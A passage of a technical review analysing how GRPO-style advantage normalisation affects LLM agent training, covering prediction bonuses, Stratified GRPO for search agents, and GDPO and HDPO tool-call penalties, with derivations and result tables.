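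HiddenRule-Gym is less informative because the smallest agent had little ability to lose. Without the bonus, it succeeded in only 10.7 per cent of games, compared with 7.7 per cent for random actions. With the bonus and the scaling, it succeeded in 14.3 per cent. The best run, in which the agent predicted more useful features and training used centring alone, reached 34.3 per cent. No run used centring alone without the bonus, so some of that gain may come from removing the scaling.

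### The variance criterion

Wang generalises from these results that, under standard-deviation scaling, a bonus is dangerous for as long as it keeps varying within groups and that variation dominates the advantages, regardless of the size of its coefficient. A bonus that soon becomes the same for every attempt should therefore be safe.

Tests with other bonuses support this only in part. One bonus rewarded the agent for stating high confidence. The agent soon did so every time, so the bonus stopped varying, and there was no collapse. Success in the 140-game test was 38.6 per cent, below the average of 44.1 per cent for three baseline runs, though the difference could be chance. Another bonus rewarded correct answers to recall questions. This bonus kept varying, so by the criterion it should have done harm, but the agent scored 44.3 per cent.

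A third bonus was given only for improvements in prediction accuracy. Wang predicted that it would be safe, because improvements stop once every prediction is correct. But average accuracy levelled off at 92 per cent, the bonus kept varying, and the success rate was 32.1 per cent. The original criterion covered only variation at the point of mastery, and Wang extended it to the whole of training after results like this one. The extended criterion fits this result, but the result is not an independent test of it.

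Wang then replaced the prediction score with random numbers that varied by the same amount. Contrary to the registered prediction, the agent didn't collapse completely, though success during training fell to 23.4 per cent. Wang concluded that a complete collapse also requires a bonus that the agent can control. Control isn't sufficient, however, since the agent could control the recall and improvement bonuses and didn't collapse with either. The criterion is therefore useful as a warning sign but not as proof that a bonus is safe.

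A separate warning rule, based on the agent's behaviour, raises an alarm when entropy has fallen, prediction accuracy is at least 95 per cent and episodes last at least 95 per cent of the allowed steps. It detected three collapses that Wang hadn't used to set the thresholds, 13 to 73 steps in advance, and raised one false alarm in eleven runs that didn't collapse.

### Published successes with prediction rewards

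Two earlier papers that Wang discusses report that rewarding predictions helps agents. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains a model to predict the next observation from the history and an action. The reward is 1 if the prediction is close enough in meaning to the real observation, and 0 otherwise. The model then trains on task success in the usual way. On ALFWorld, the two stages reached 87.9 per cent over three runs, compared with 81.0 for training on task success alone.

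The prediction stage uses GRPO with standard-deviation scaling, so scaling a prediction reward isn't harmful in itself. Wang points out that this reward measures accuracy rather than the change in accuracy. A more direct explanation is that the history and action are fixed in advance, so the model can't make its task easier by staying in a predictable place. The prediction reward also never shares a group with a task reward whose relative size matters.

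This paper warns that predicting exact wording can lead to model collapse. Wang also cites this warning as anticipating the dark-room result, but it concerns supervised training on observation text, which involves no reward or group comparison.

The other success is *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a three-billion-parameter model that chooses actions from images. A language model judged how accurately the agent described the current state and predicted the next one. The agent averaged 0.82 over five tasks, compared with 0.21 before training. Rewarding accuracy accounts for only a small part of that gain, since training the agent to write such descriptions and predictions without that reward already gave 0.76. The Dark Room paper says that *VAGEN* doesn't report whether it divides by a group's standard deviation. *VAGEN*'s formulas use PPO with a learned value model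 and contain no such division, so its success fits the Dark Room results better than the Dark Room paper claims.

In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) describe a case where the coefficient cancelled and training still helped. Their model gets +1 for an answer that agrees with the majority of its attempts and −1 for any other. Majority answers also get a bonus or penalty of at most 0.05, depending on how the model's uncertainty varies over the answer. When all the attempts agree, their rewards differ only in this bonus, and Gwak and Ritter show that its coefficient approximately cancels here too. The bonus still raised average accuracy over four benchmarks by about two percentage points.

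The bonus depends on rankings within the group, so its variation can hardly fade during training, and it would count as a risk under the variance criterion. But the model trained for only two passes over 30 mathematics problems, which may be too little training for a collapse to develop.

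## Comparing trajectories with different numbers of searches: Stratified GRPO

When GRPO trains a search agent, it compares attempts that answer from memory with attempts that search once or several times. *Stratified GRPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this comparison is unfair, and compares each attempt only with attempts at the same question that made the same number of searches. Agents trained this way searched more often and answered more questions correctly. But agents also learn how many searches to make from the comparison that this method removes.

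### Advantages within a stratum

A stratum is the set of trajectories in a group that made the same number of search calls. Write $\bar R$ for the mean reward of the group and $\bar R_k$ for the mean reward of the trajectories with $k$ searches. The centred reward of a trajectory with $k$ searches splits into two parts:

$$R_i-\bar R=(R_i-\bar R_k)+(\bar R_k-\bar R).$$

The last bracket is the cross-stratum offset, which is the same for all trajectories in a stratum. Zhu and colleagues call it a bias and remove it, leaving $R_i-\bar R_k$, which they divide by the standard deviation of the rewards in the stratum.

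The table shows a group with two one-search and two tool-free trajectories.

| Trajectory | Reward | Offset | GRPO advantage | Stratified advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 | 0 |
| One search | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 | 0 |
| No search | 1 | −0.25 | +0.58 | +1 |
| No search | 0 | −0.25 | −1.73 | −1 |

The GRPO advantages add up to +1.15 for the one-search trajectories and −1.15 for the tool-free ones, so the update pushes the policy towards searching. The stratified advantages add up to zero in each stratum, so the update doesn't push the policy either way. If both tool-free attempts had failed, each stratum would be a uniform group and all four stratified advantages would be zero, even though searching had worked every time and answering from memory never had.

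A trajectory that is alone in its stratum also gets an advantage of zero. If an agent makes three searches in 10 per cent of its attempts, a three-search attempt will be the only one in its group of eight 48 per cent of the time. When every trajectory in a group makes the same number of searches, there is only one stratum, the offset is zero and the method is identical to GRPO.

### The question-answering experiments

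Zhu and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters. The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and had at most four turns. Each group had eight trajectories.

Zhu and colleagues tested their method on seven benchmarks, three with single-hop questions, which need one fact, and four with multi-hop questions, which need several facts combined. The baselines included prompting methods, supervised training, Search-R1 trained with PPO, and ordinary GRPO. Zhu and colleagues recommend blending the stratified advantage with the GRPO advantage. This raised average accuracy from 33.3 per cent under GRPO to 41.6 per cent for the base model, and from 29.2 to 40.5 per cent for the instruction-tuned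 model, which is the paper's headline gain of 11.3 points. A later conference version of *Stratified GRPO* adds tests on deep-research tasks and reports gains of up to 12.6 points.

For the base model, the whole gain came from multi-hop questions. More than half of it came from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions but has the same weight in the average as much larger benchmarks. For the instruction-tuned model, the 11.3-point gain is over a GRPO run whose reward collapsed during training.

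Zhu and colleagues attribute this collapse to the offset, but search agents can collapse for other reasons. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes two explanations from earlier work. Deng and colleagues attribute collapse to GRPO penalising correct actions in failed trajectories, while *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) attributes the instability to an imbalance between positive and negative advantages.

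The GRPO baseline also looks weak. *Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, 2026) ran ordinary GRPO on the same two models, with the same training datasets, the same kind of retriever and a limit of four searches. After one round of training, the base model averaged 41.3 per cent on the same seven benchmarks, and the instruction-tuned model averaged 41.5. The two projects differ in group size and probably in training length, so these figures aren't a fair basis for ranking the methods, but they show that ordinary GRPO can reach about the same accuracy as Stratified GRPO without removing the offset.

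The other main evidence is the number of searches. The base model trained with GRPO stayed at around one search per question, while Stratified GRPO settled at about 2.5. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the offset stopped GRPO from exploring beyond one search. However, GRPO doesn't always have this effect. Zhao and colleagues used it to train models with seven or eight billion parameters on final answers alone, and these averaged 1.7 to 2.1 searches under a limit of four. With a limit of 32, the average rose to about eight. Their models were larger than Zhu's and all their training questions were multi-hop, so searching again was more likely to help. More searching wasn't better in itself, since the agent with the limit of 32 scored about five points lower than the one with the limit of four.

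### Two parts of the gradient

Let $p_k$ be the probability that the agent makes $k$ searches and $\mu_k$ its expected reward when it does. The expected reward is $J=\sum_k p_k\mu_k$, and the product rule gives

$$\nabla J=\underbrace{\sum_k p_k\nabla\mu_k}_{\text{within types}}+\underbrace{\sum_k \mu_k\nabla p_k}_{\text{between types}}.$$

The within-type sum covers changes in how well the agent does with a given number of searches, and the between-type sum covers changes in how often it performs each number of searches.

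Theorem 3 of *Stratified GRPO* gives the expected update under full stratification as

$$\sum_k\frac{p_k}{\sigma_k+\delta}\,\nabla\mu_k,$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the reward with $k$ searches and $\delta$ is the usual small constant. This is the within-type sum with different weights. The between-type sum is missing, and the proof describes the step at which it disappears as the one where "the structural part of the gradient is eliminated".

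The offset is what supplies the between-type sum in GRPO. In a large group, the offset for $k$ searches is $\mu_k-J$. Averaged over all trajectories, the vectors $u$ of those with $k$ searches add up to $\nabla p_k$, which follows from a lemma in the same proof. The offset therefore contributes

$$\sum_k(\mu_k-J)\,\nabla p_k=\sum_k\mu_k\nabla p_k,$$

because the probabilities $p_k$ sum to 1 and their gradients sum to zero. GRPO also divides this by the group's standard deviation, which changes its size but not its direction.

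Suppose an agent's only parameter is the log-odds of searching. It searches half the time and earns an average reward of 0.7 when it searches and 0.3 when it doesn't. The true gradient is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, in favour of searching. The fully stratified update is zero on average, so the agent would never learn to search more.

Zhu and colleagues use "bias" in a different sense. They prove that when strata have different mean rewards, the average GRPO advantage within a stratum isn't zero, whereas the average stratified advantage is zero. That is correct, but a non-zero average is what makes an update favour one number of searches over another. A gradient estimate is normally called biased if its expected value differs from the true gradient. By that standard, centring alone is unbiased apart from the harmless factor of $(G-1)/G$, and stratification is biased.

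The theory of baselines leads to the same conclusion. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) shows that a baseline can bias the gradient if it depends on the agent's own action. A stratum's mean depends on the action because the agent chooses how many searches to make. An action-dependent baseline can still give a correct gradient if the training code adds back the gradient of the baseline's expected value, a correction that *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examines. If the stratum means are treated as fixed, this correction is $\sum_k\mu_k\nabla p_k$, which is the between-type sum again.

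Zhu and colleagues also prove that stratification lowers the variance of the advantages by exactly the variance of the offsets. Lower variance is useful when it removes noise. But in a group with two successful searches and two failed tool-free attempts, stratification lowers the variance of the centred rewards from 0.25 to 0, so the agent learns nothing from the group.

### Searching again after a failed search

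Without the between-type sum, the within-type sum can be misleading even about the choice it seems not to affect. Suppose an agent's first search finds the right page half the time. When it does, the agent answers and earns 0.8 on average. When it doesn't, the agent is equally likely to answer at once, earning 0.1 on average, or to search again. The table shows how the two sums change with the probability of searching again after a failure, for three values of a second search.

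| Average reward after a second search | Within-type sum | Between-type sum | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (helpful) | +0.23 | −0.08 | +0.15 |
| 0.1 (useless) | +0.23 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 0 (harmful) | +0.23 | −0.28 | −0.05 |

The within-type sum favours a second search in all three cases. Full stratification compares an agent that gives up after a failed search with other one-search attempts, most of which found the right page, so its advantage is strongly negative. If the agent searches again, it is compared only with other attempts whose first search failed, and its average advantage is zero. Second searches therefore become more common whether or not they help. Dividing by each stratum's standard deviation changes the size of this bias but not its sign.

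This may explain part of the rise in searches under Stratified GRPO. The rise in multi-hop accuracy suggests that many of the extra searches were useful, but the search count alone can't show that. A better test would be to cut trajectories short after the first search, make the agent answer, and compare its accuracy with that of the full trajectories.

### When a poor early average misleads GRPO

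The exploration argument doesn't depend on calling the offset a bias. Zhu and colleagues point out that GRPO lowers the probability of any stratum whose mean reward is below the group's, even if it contains good strategies that the agent hasn't discovered yet. The agent then samples that stratum less often and has fewer chances to discover those strategies.

Multi-search trajectories can have a lower average reward without causing this problem. In the first row of the table, two-search trajectories average a reward of 0.4 and one-search trajectories 0.57, because the agent searches again only when the first search has failed. GRPO's expected update still favours searching again, since the within-type sum outweighs the between-type sum.

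GRPO can discourage an agent from making several searches before it has learned to use them well. Suppose an agent decides at the start to make one search in 80 per cent of its attempts and two in the other 20 per cent. Its average reward is 0.40 with one search and only 0.25 with two, because it writes poor follow-up queries. The overall average is 0.37, so the offsets are +0.03 and −0.12, and GRPO makes two-search attempts rarer. This raises the expected reward for now. But if practice would raise the two-search average to 0.60, the agent would do better in the long run by continuing to make two searches. The gradient measures only the effect of a small change to the current policy, so it leaves out what the agent could learn later. GRPO gets stuck on one search if the agent almost stops writing follow-up queries before they improve.

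Full stratification helps here by removing the pressure to stop, but it has two weaknesses. A rare multi-search success is often alone in its stratum and gets an advantage of zero, whereas GRPO would give a lone success among eight attempts +2.65. Also, once two searches earn 0.60, stratification does not train the agent to prefer them. Stratifying strongly early in training and restoring the offset later would fit the argument better than using one setting throughout.

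Multi-search attempts can also have a low average because the search engine has nothing useful to return. Zhao and colleagues checked the 2018 Wikipedia collection that many search agents train on, including those in *Stratified GRPO*. For 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions, the collection lacked documents that the datasets list as supporting the answer. In 866 GRPO groups on these questions, some answers were still right and others wrong, and the right ones probably came from memory. Searching has little value in such groups, so the offset will rarely raise its advantage and may lower it. Adding the missing documents raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the training methods they compared. Stratification would have removed the misleading offset on these questions, but it couldn't have made searching useful.

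### Blending the two advantages

The recommended version of Stratified GRPO mixes the stratified advantage with the ordinary one:

$$A^{\text{blend}}_i=\alpha A^{\text{strat}}_i+(1-\alpha)A^{\text{GRPO}}_i.$$

The stratified advantage contains no offset, so the blend keeps a fraction $1-\alpha$ of GRPO's offset. Zhu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.8 for the instruction-tuned model and 0.6 for the base model, which keeps 20 and 40 per cent of the between-type sum, respectively. In the group of four above, $\alpha=0.8$ gives each one-search success an advantage of +0.12 instead of zero. The advantages of the one-search trajectories then sum to +0.23, a fifth of their total under GRPO.

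The table shows the ablation, with average accuracy in per cent.

| Model and benchmarks | GRPO | Full stratification | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, three single-hop | 50.1 | 48.0 | 50.1 |
| Base, four multi-hop | 20.8 | 28.2 | 35.3 |
| Base, all seven | 33.3 | 36.7 | 41.6 |
| Instruction-tuned, three single-hop | 41.0 | 48.9 | 49.9 |
| Instruction-tuned, four multi-hop | 20.3 | 33.2 | 33.5 |
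| Instruction-tuned, all seven | 29.2 | 39.9 | 40.5 |

For the base model, restoring 40 per cent of the offset raised the score 4.9 points above full stratification, a larger gain than the 3.4 points full stratification had added over GRPO. If the offset were only a source of error, one would expect restoring so much of it to lower the score. About half of the 4.9 points again comes from Bamboogle. For the instruction-tuned model, the blend added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

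Another reason for blending, according to Zhu and colleagues, is that advantages are noisy in strata with few trajectories. A stratum with only one trajectory provides no signal, and the blend gives that trajectory a share of the ordinary advantage. The ablation can't separate this benefit from the effect of restoring the between-type sum. Two further runs could separate them, one that merges small strata with their neighbours and one that adds back only the offset. The paper also doesn't report how many searches the fully stratified agents made, which would help show whether the missing offset leads to too much searching.

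### Methods that keep the comparison between types

Developers of hybrid reasoning models, which can either reason at length or answer directly, face a similar choice. *Thinkless* (2025) reports that ordinary GRPO can make such a model settle on one mode early in training, which supports the worry about exploration. But it gives a different cause. A single token selects the mode, and its learning signal is weak compared with those of the hundreds or thousands of tokens in the response. *Thinkless* therefore gives the choice of mode its own term in the loss.

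*Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) samples a separate set of answers in each mode. It rewards answers for belonging to the better mode and for being good within their mode, with an adjustable weight on the comparison between modes. *Mixture-of-Visual-Thoughts* (2025) also samples both modes equally, by fixing the opening words that select the mode, and gives those words an advantage based on how the two modes performed. Sampling a fixed number of answers in each mode keeps a mode in the training data even if its early average is poor, and preserves the evidence about which mode works better. A search agent could do the same by making a set number of attempts with and without a second search.

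More recent search agents also keep comparisons across the whole group. *EG-GRPO* (2026) gives each trajectory an ordinary GRPO advantage and computes a separate advantage for each step, using steps from similar situations. If a step has too few matches, the method compares it with a wider set of steps. *Search-G1* (2026) normalises rewards over the whole group and uses a reward that accounts for the decision to search. Some reward terms distinguish good searches from poor ones among correct trajectories that searched. Others compare searching with answering directly, and favour direct answers more strongly when the model is better able to answer without searching.

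## Charging for tool calls: GDPO and Metis

A tool call takes time and often costs money. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out that both increase with each later turn, because the tool's output stays in the context and the agent processes it again. Developers therefore often add a reward term that favours fewer calls. The reward then has one part for accuracy and one for tool use, and the developer has to decide how much gain in accuracy justifies an extra call.

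GRPO normally adds the parts of the reward together and normalises the sum. *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA in January 2026, normalises each part separately. *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, April 2026) does much the same for tool-call penalties. Separate normalisation stops a large reward from masking a small one, but it also cancels the size of the penalty that the developer set for each call.

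### Different rewards, identical advantages

The small example in *GDPO* has two trajectories and two rewards, each 0 or 1, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format. The table shows the advantages of the two trajectories for each pair of total rewards.

| Total rewards | Summed, then centred and scaled | Summed, then only centred | Each reward normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
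| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

These figures use the sample standard deviation. The population version would give ±1 and ±2 instead of ±0.71 and ±1.41. With either version, GRPO gives a trajectory the same advantage over a complete failure whether it earns one point or both.

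The division causes this loss, not the addition, since centring alone gives the first two rows different advantages. *GDPO* acknowledges this, but its counts for larger groups show that centring alone produces only slightly more distinct sets of advantages than ordinary GRPO, while separate normalisation produces many more.

Normalising each reward separately gives more distinct advantages, but not necessarily better ones. Suppose one trajectory in a group of eight has a correct answer in the wrong format, four have a wrong answer in the right format, and three have neither. The correct one gets +2.65 for its answer and −1 for its format, a total of +1.65. Each of the four gets −0.38 and +1, a total of +0.62, although all five earned one point. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that separate normalisation can treat equal totals differently, and presents this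 as keeping information that summing discards. It may well be sensible to favour the rarer achievement, but a developer who wanted to maximise the sum is now optimising a different objective.

Separate normalisation doesn't always recover a difference between trajectories either. *GDPO* gives an example with three trajectories, where one reward is 1, 1, 0 and the other is 0, 0, 1. The totals are all 1, so GRPO gives every trajectory zero advantage. *GDPO* claims that separate normalisation would give non-zero advantages, but with equal weights they are still zero, because the first reward contributes +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41 and the second contributes exactly the opposite.

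With $K$ rewards and a weight $w_k$ for each, the full method computes

$$A_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{R_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

and then normalises these sums over the whole batch, so that advantages don't grow as the developer adds rewards. Without this last step, some training runs failed to converge. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) works out its effect when there is only one reward. If $M$ of the $B$ groups in a batch contain differing rewards, every GRPO advantage grows by a factor of $\sqrt{B/M}$, which is 2.2 when a fifth of the groups do. The factor is the same for every group, so it can't restore the reward unit that the first division removed.

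### Results for GDPO

The tool-calling experiment used two small Qwen2.5 models, 4,000 training examples and groups of four rollouts. The format reward was 0 or 1. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and values matched a reference. The table shows Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard results as percentages, averaged over five runs.

| Model and training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
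|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, untrained | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| 1.5 billion, GRPO without scaling | 29.3 | 0 |
| 1.5 billion, GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3 billion parameters, untrained | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| 3 billion, GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

GDPO gained 2.6 and 1.7 points of accuracy over GRPO. Neither reward penalised tool calls, and no model scored above 5 per cent on the multi-turn tasks, so these results are little evidence about agents that must limit their calls. The zero for unscaled GRPO probably has to do with the ranges of the rewards. Correctness can vary by 6 points and format by only 1, and centring leaves that imbalance in place. A larger weight on format might have fixed it, but the tool-calling experiment didn't vary the weights.

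In a mathematics experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model got one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward had a weight of 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Halving the weight hardly changed how often answers ran over, whether the rewards were summed before normalisation or normalised separately, as in GDPO, because the length reward was so much easier to earn. Weights had a more predictable effect once only correct answers could earn the length reward. With that condition, the most accurate summed run averaged 70.6 per cent over five benchmarks, with 20.2 per cent of answers too long. The most accurate GDPO run averaged 71.2 per cent, with 13.8 per cent too long. For every summed run in the sweep, there is a GDPO run that beats it on both measures. The accuracy margins are small and the paper doesn't report repeated runs, but this is still the best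 evidence for separate normalisation, because the summed version was also tested at several weights.

Other researchers have had less success with GDPO. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, used seven rewards to train models to write code. GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other at three of four model sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at the largest. *What Broke & Why* logs four failed attempts to use GDPO and attributes two of them to dilution. One of these two had five rewards, and if all five have the same spread after normalisation, correctness gets only a fifth of the weight. Of the other two runs, one was unstable and had conflicting rewards, and the other ran out of memory, so the four are weak evidence about the method itself. The guide recommends counting secondary rewards only when the answer is correct.

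### How Metis charges for tools

Yan and colleagues build that condition into their method. Their agent, Metis, answers questions about images and can run Python code, search the web for text or search with an image. It starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Their training method, Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization (HDPO), computes two advantages for each trajectory.

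The accuracy reward is 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format, and HDPO normalises it over all 16 trajectories in the group. The tool reward for a correct trajectory is

$$R^{\text{tool}}=\frac{1}{T+1},$$

where $T$ is the number of tool calls. HDPO normalises it over the correct trajectories only. An incorrect trajectory gets a tool advantage of zero, and so does every trajectory if fewer than two are correct. The final loss gives the accuracy advantage a weight of 1 and the tool advantage a weight of 0.15.

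The table applies this to a group of four in which every trajectory has the right format.

| Trajectory | Tool reward | Accuracy advantage | Tool advantage | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no calls | 1 | +0.58 | +1.34 | +0.78 |
| Correct, one call | 0.5 | +0.58 | −0.27 | +0.54 |
| Correct, three calls | 0.25 | +0.58 | −1.07 | +0.42 |
| Incorrect, no calls | – | −1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |

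Counting the incorrect trajectory as a tool reward of 0 would lower the mean and give the one-call success a tool-use advantage of +0.17 instead of −0.27. Leaving incorrect trajectories out avoids this.

The small weight also ensures that, leaving format aside, a correct answer in a mixed group of 16 always ranks above an incorrect one, however many tool calls it took. Their accuracy advantages differ by at least 2, because the standard deviation of a pass/fail reward is at most half the gap between passing and failing. The tool term can lower the correct trajectory's total by at most 0.15 × √14, or about 0.56.

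The main result is that tool use fell from 98 per cent under ordinary GRPO to 2 per cent, while accuracy rose. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the untrained model, for GRPO on accuracy alone, and for three weights on the tool advantage. V* and HRBench test the perception of details in images, CharXiv tests reasoning about charts, and MathVista tests visual mathematics.

| Training | V* | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | CharXiv reasoning | MathVista |
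|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 46.3 | 76.3 |
| GRPO, accuracy only | 88.7 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 76.9 |
| HDPO, weight 0.10 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 |
| HDPO, weight 0.15 | 91.1 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 78.0 |
| HDPO, weight 0.20 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 77.2 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that unnecessary tool calls add noise that hurts the answers, and that a weight of 0.20 suppresses calls the agent needs. Both conclusions are plausible, but at 0.20 only the V* score is below that of accuracy-only GRPO.

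### Whether a mild penalty washes out

Yan and colleagues argue that developers couldn't have achieved this with an ordinary summed reward. A large penalty makes the agent avoid tools it needs, and a small one disappears among the much larger differences in accuracy. They support the second half with an expansion for small penalties. If each call costs $\lambda$, a tilde marks a reward with its group mean subtracted, and $\sigma_{\text{acc}}$ is the standard deviation of the accuracy reward, then

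$$A_i=\frac{\tilde R^{\text{acc}}_i-\lambda\tilde T_i}{\sigma}\approx\frac{\tilde R^{\text{acc}}_i}{\sigma_{\text{acc}}}+\text{a term proportional to }\lambda .$$

This is correct when some trajectories succeed and others fail. But if all succeed, $\sigma_{\text{acc}}$ is zero and the expansion doesn't apply. The rewards then differ only because of the tool calls, so normalisation cancels $\lambda$, as it does the coefficient of the prediction bonus in ALFWorld.

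In a group of eight correct trajectories, where one uses no tools and seven make one call each, the tool-free trajectory gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. These values are the same whether the penalty per call is a tenth or a millionth of the reward for a correct answer, as long as the penalty isn't so small that the constant in the denominator matters. The table shows how far the advantage of a tool-free success exceeds that of a one-call success, both in this group and in a mixed group where four trajectories are correct, one of those four uses no tools, and the other seven trajectories make one call each.

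| Cost of one call | Gap in the mixed group | Gap in the all-correct group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 3.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 3.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 3.02 |
| HDPO with a weight of 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

So a mild summed penalty has almost no effect on tasks that the agent sometimes fails and a very strong effect on tasks that it always solves. Simple tasks produce all-correct groups, so the penalty is strong on them, although Yan and colleagues claim that it is powerless against overuse there. With a success rate of 99 per cent, 85 per cent of groups of 16 are all correct. HDPO makes the tool penalty stronger in the mixed group and almost seven times weaker in the all-correct one.

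The claim would hold if the training code discarded every group whose responses were all correct or all incorrect before computing advantages, as dynamic sampling can. Yan and colleagues filtered their prompts beforehand, keeping only those with both successes and failures in eight attempts. That makes all-correct groups rarer at the start, but they would become more common as the agent improved.

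They also object that a correct trajectory with many tool calls can earn the same total reward as an incorrect one with none. This can happen only if the tool-call penalty is about as large as the reward for a correct answer, so the objection applies only to heavy penalties.

A better objection to a summed penalty comes from the same cancellation. Suppose all eight trajectories fail and one of them used no tools. That one gets an advantage of +2.65, so the agent learns to avoid tools on its hardest tasks, where it may need them most. Lowering the penalty doesn't help. HDPO avoids this because failures get no tool advantage. A summed reward can also avoid it, without separate normalisation, if only correct trajectories can earn the tool bonus. Every trajectory in a failed group then has the same total reward, so the advantages are zero.

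Even among correct answers, giving a large advantage to the only one reached without the tool is risky, because it may have been a guess. *Translate-R1* (2026), which trains a model to decide when a translation tool is worth using, penalises tool use only when a minimum number of the group's tool-free attempts are correct. This precaution seems sensible, and HDPO lacks it.

Summed penalties can strongly discourage tool use. *CARE-PO* reports that a 27-billion-parameter agent trained with a conventional efficiency reward stopped calling tools partway through training. Scaling might explain this, but so might a penalty that was too high. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) proves that, under a summed reward, answering directly has a higher expected reward than using any tool whenever the penalty for tool use outweighs the accuracy gained. An agent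 that stops using a tool in that case is correctly optimising the reward the developer set, although it may stop before it has learned to use the tool well.

### What the Metis ablation leaves open

The ablation compares every HDPO run with a run that doesn't penalise tool use. Yan and colleagues don't include a run with a summed penalty, tuned or not, in the main text or the appendix. The results therefore show that penalising tool use in this way works, but not that summing the rewards would have failed.

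HDPO also changes several things at once. It rewards using fewer tools only in correct trajectories, compares their tool use only with each other, and scales the two rewards separately. The most useful missing experiment would sum the rewards, keep the same condition on correctness, and try a few different penalties. If it matched HDPO, the gains could be attributed to that condition.

The accuracy gains are also less certain than they look. The V* score goes from 88.0 to 91.1 to 87.4 as the weight rises from 0.10 to 0.20. The paper doesn't report repeated runs, so the peak could be a real optimum or variation between runs. The headline comparison uses the version that scored best on these benchmarks, so some of its lead is probably luck. The ablation table also doesn't give the number of tool calls at each weight, which would show whether the weight controls tool use as intended.

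The training data made it easier for Metis to learn to avoid unnecessary tool calls. Yan and colleagues removed tool-using demonstrations for questions that the original model answered correctly in all eight attempts without tools. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge to discard demonstrations with pointless calls, and added demonstrations that used no tools. The system prompt also includes an instruction to minimise unnecessary tool use. The ablation runs share their training data, so the filtering can't explain the differences between them, but it may explain some of Metis's lead over other agents. HDPO might also work less well for an agent whose demonstrations contain many needless calls.

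### The exchange rate between accuracy and cost

If a developer gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.01 per tool call, one call offsets a hundredth of a correct answer. A call is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point. Summing the reward and penalties before scaling preserves this exchange rate within each group because, as Hu and colleagues point out, all the parts share one divisor and so keep their relative weights. The rate is lost only between groups, because each group has its own divisor.

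Separate scaling loses it within the group as well. The cost term is $\lambda T$ and its standard deviation is $\lambda\sigma_T$, where $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of the number of calls, so $\lambda$ cancels in every group. What remains is the ratio of the loss weights, $w_{\text{tool}}/w_{\text{acc}}$, multiplied by a ratio of standard deviations:

$$\text{price of one call}=\frac{w_{\text{tool}}}{w_{\text{acc}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{acc}}}{\sigma_T}.$$

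The penalty for a tool call is measured here as a fraction of the benefit of a correct answer. Suppose half of a group's trajectories are correct, and the weights are 1 for correctness and 0.15 for tool use. If half the trajectories make no calls and half make one, the penalty is 0.15 per call. If half make none and half make ten, it is 0.015 per call. The penalty is ten times smaller only because the number of calls varies more within the group.

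HDPO uses $1/(T+1)$ instead of a fixed penalty per call, but normalisation has a similar effect. If a group has exactly two correct trajectories, the one with fewer calls gets a tool advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, whether they made 0 and 1 calls, 10 and 11, or 0 and 10.

The gain in success rate needed to justify a tool call also depends on how often the agent already uses tools. Suppose it succeeds half the time without a tool and can make at most one call. In large groups, with HDPO's weights, an agent that uses the tool in half its attempts will learn to use it more only if the tool raises the success rate by at least 8 percentage points. An agent that uses the tool in 90 per cent of its attempts needs a gain of about 14 points, because its tool-free successes are rarer and each one gets a larger tool advantage. This works against the agent's existing habit, which may be what the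 developer wants, but no single value of the weight corresponds to a fixed amount of money or time per call.

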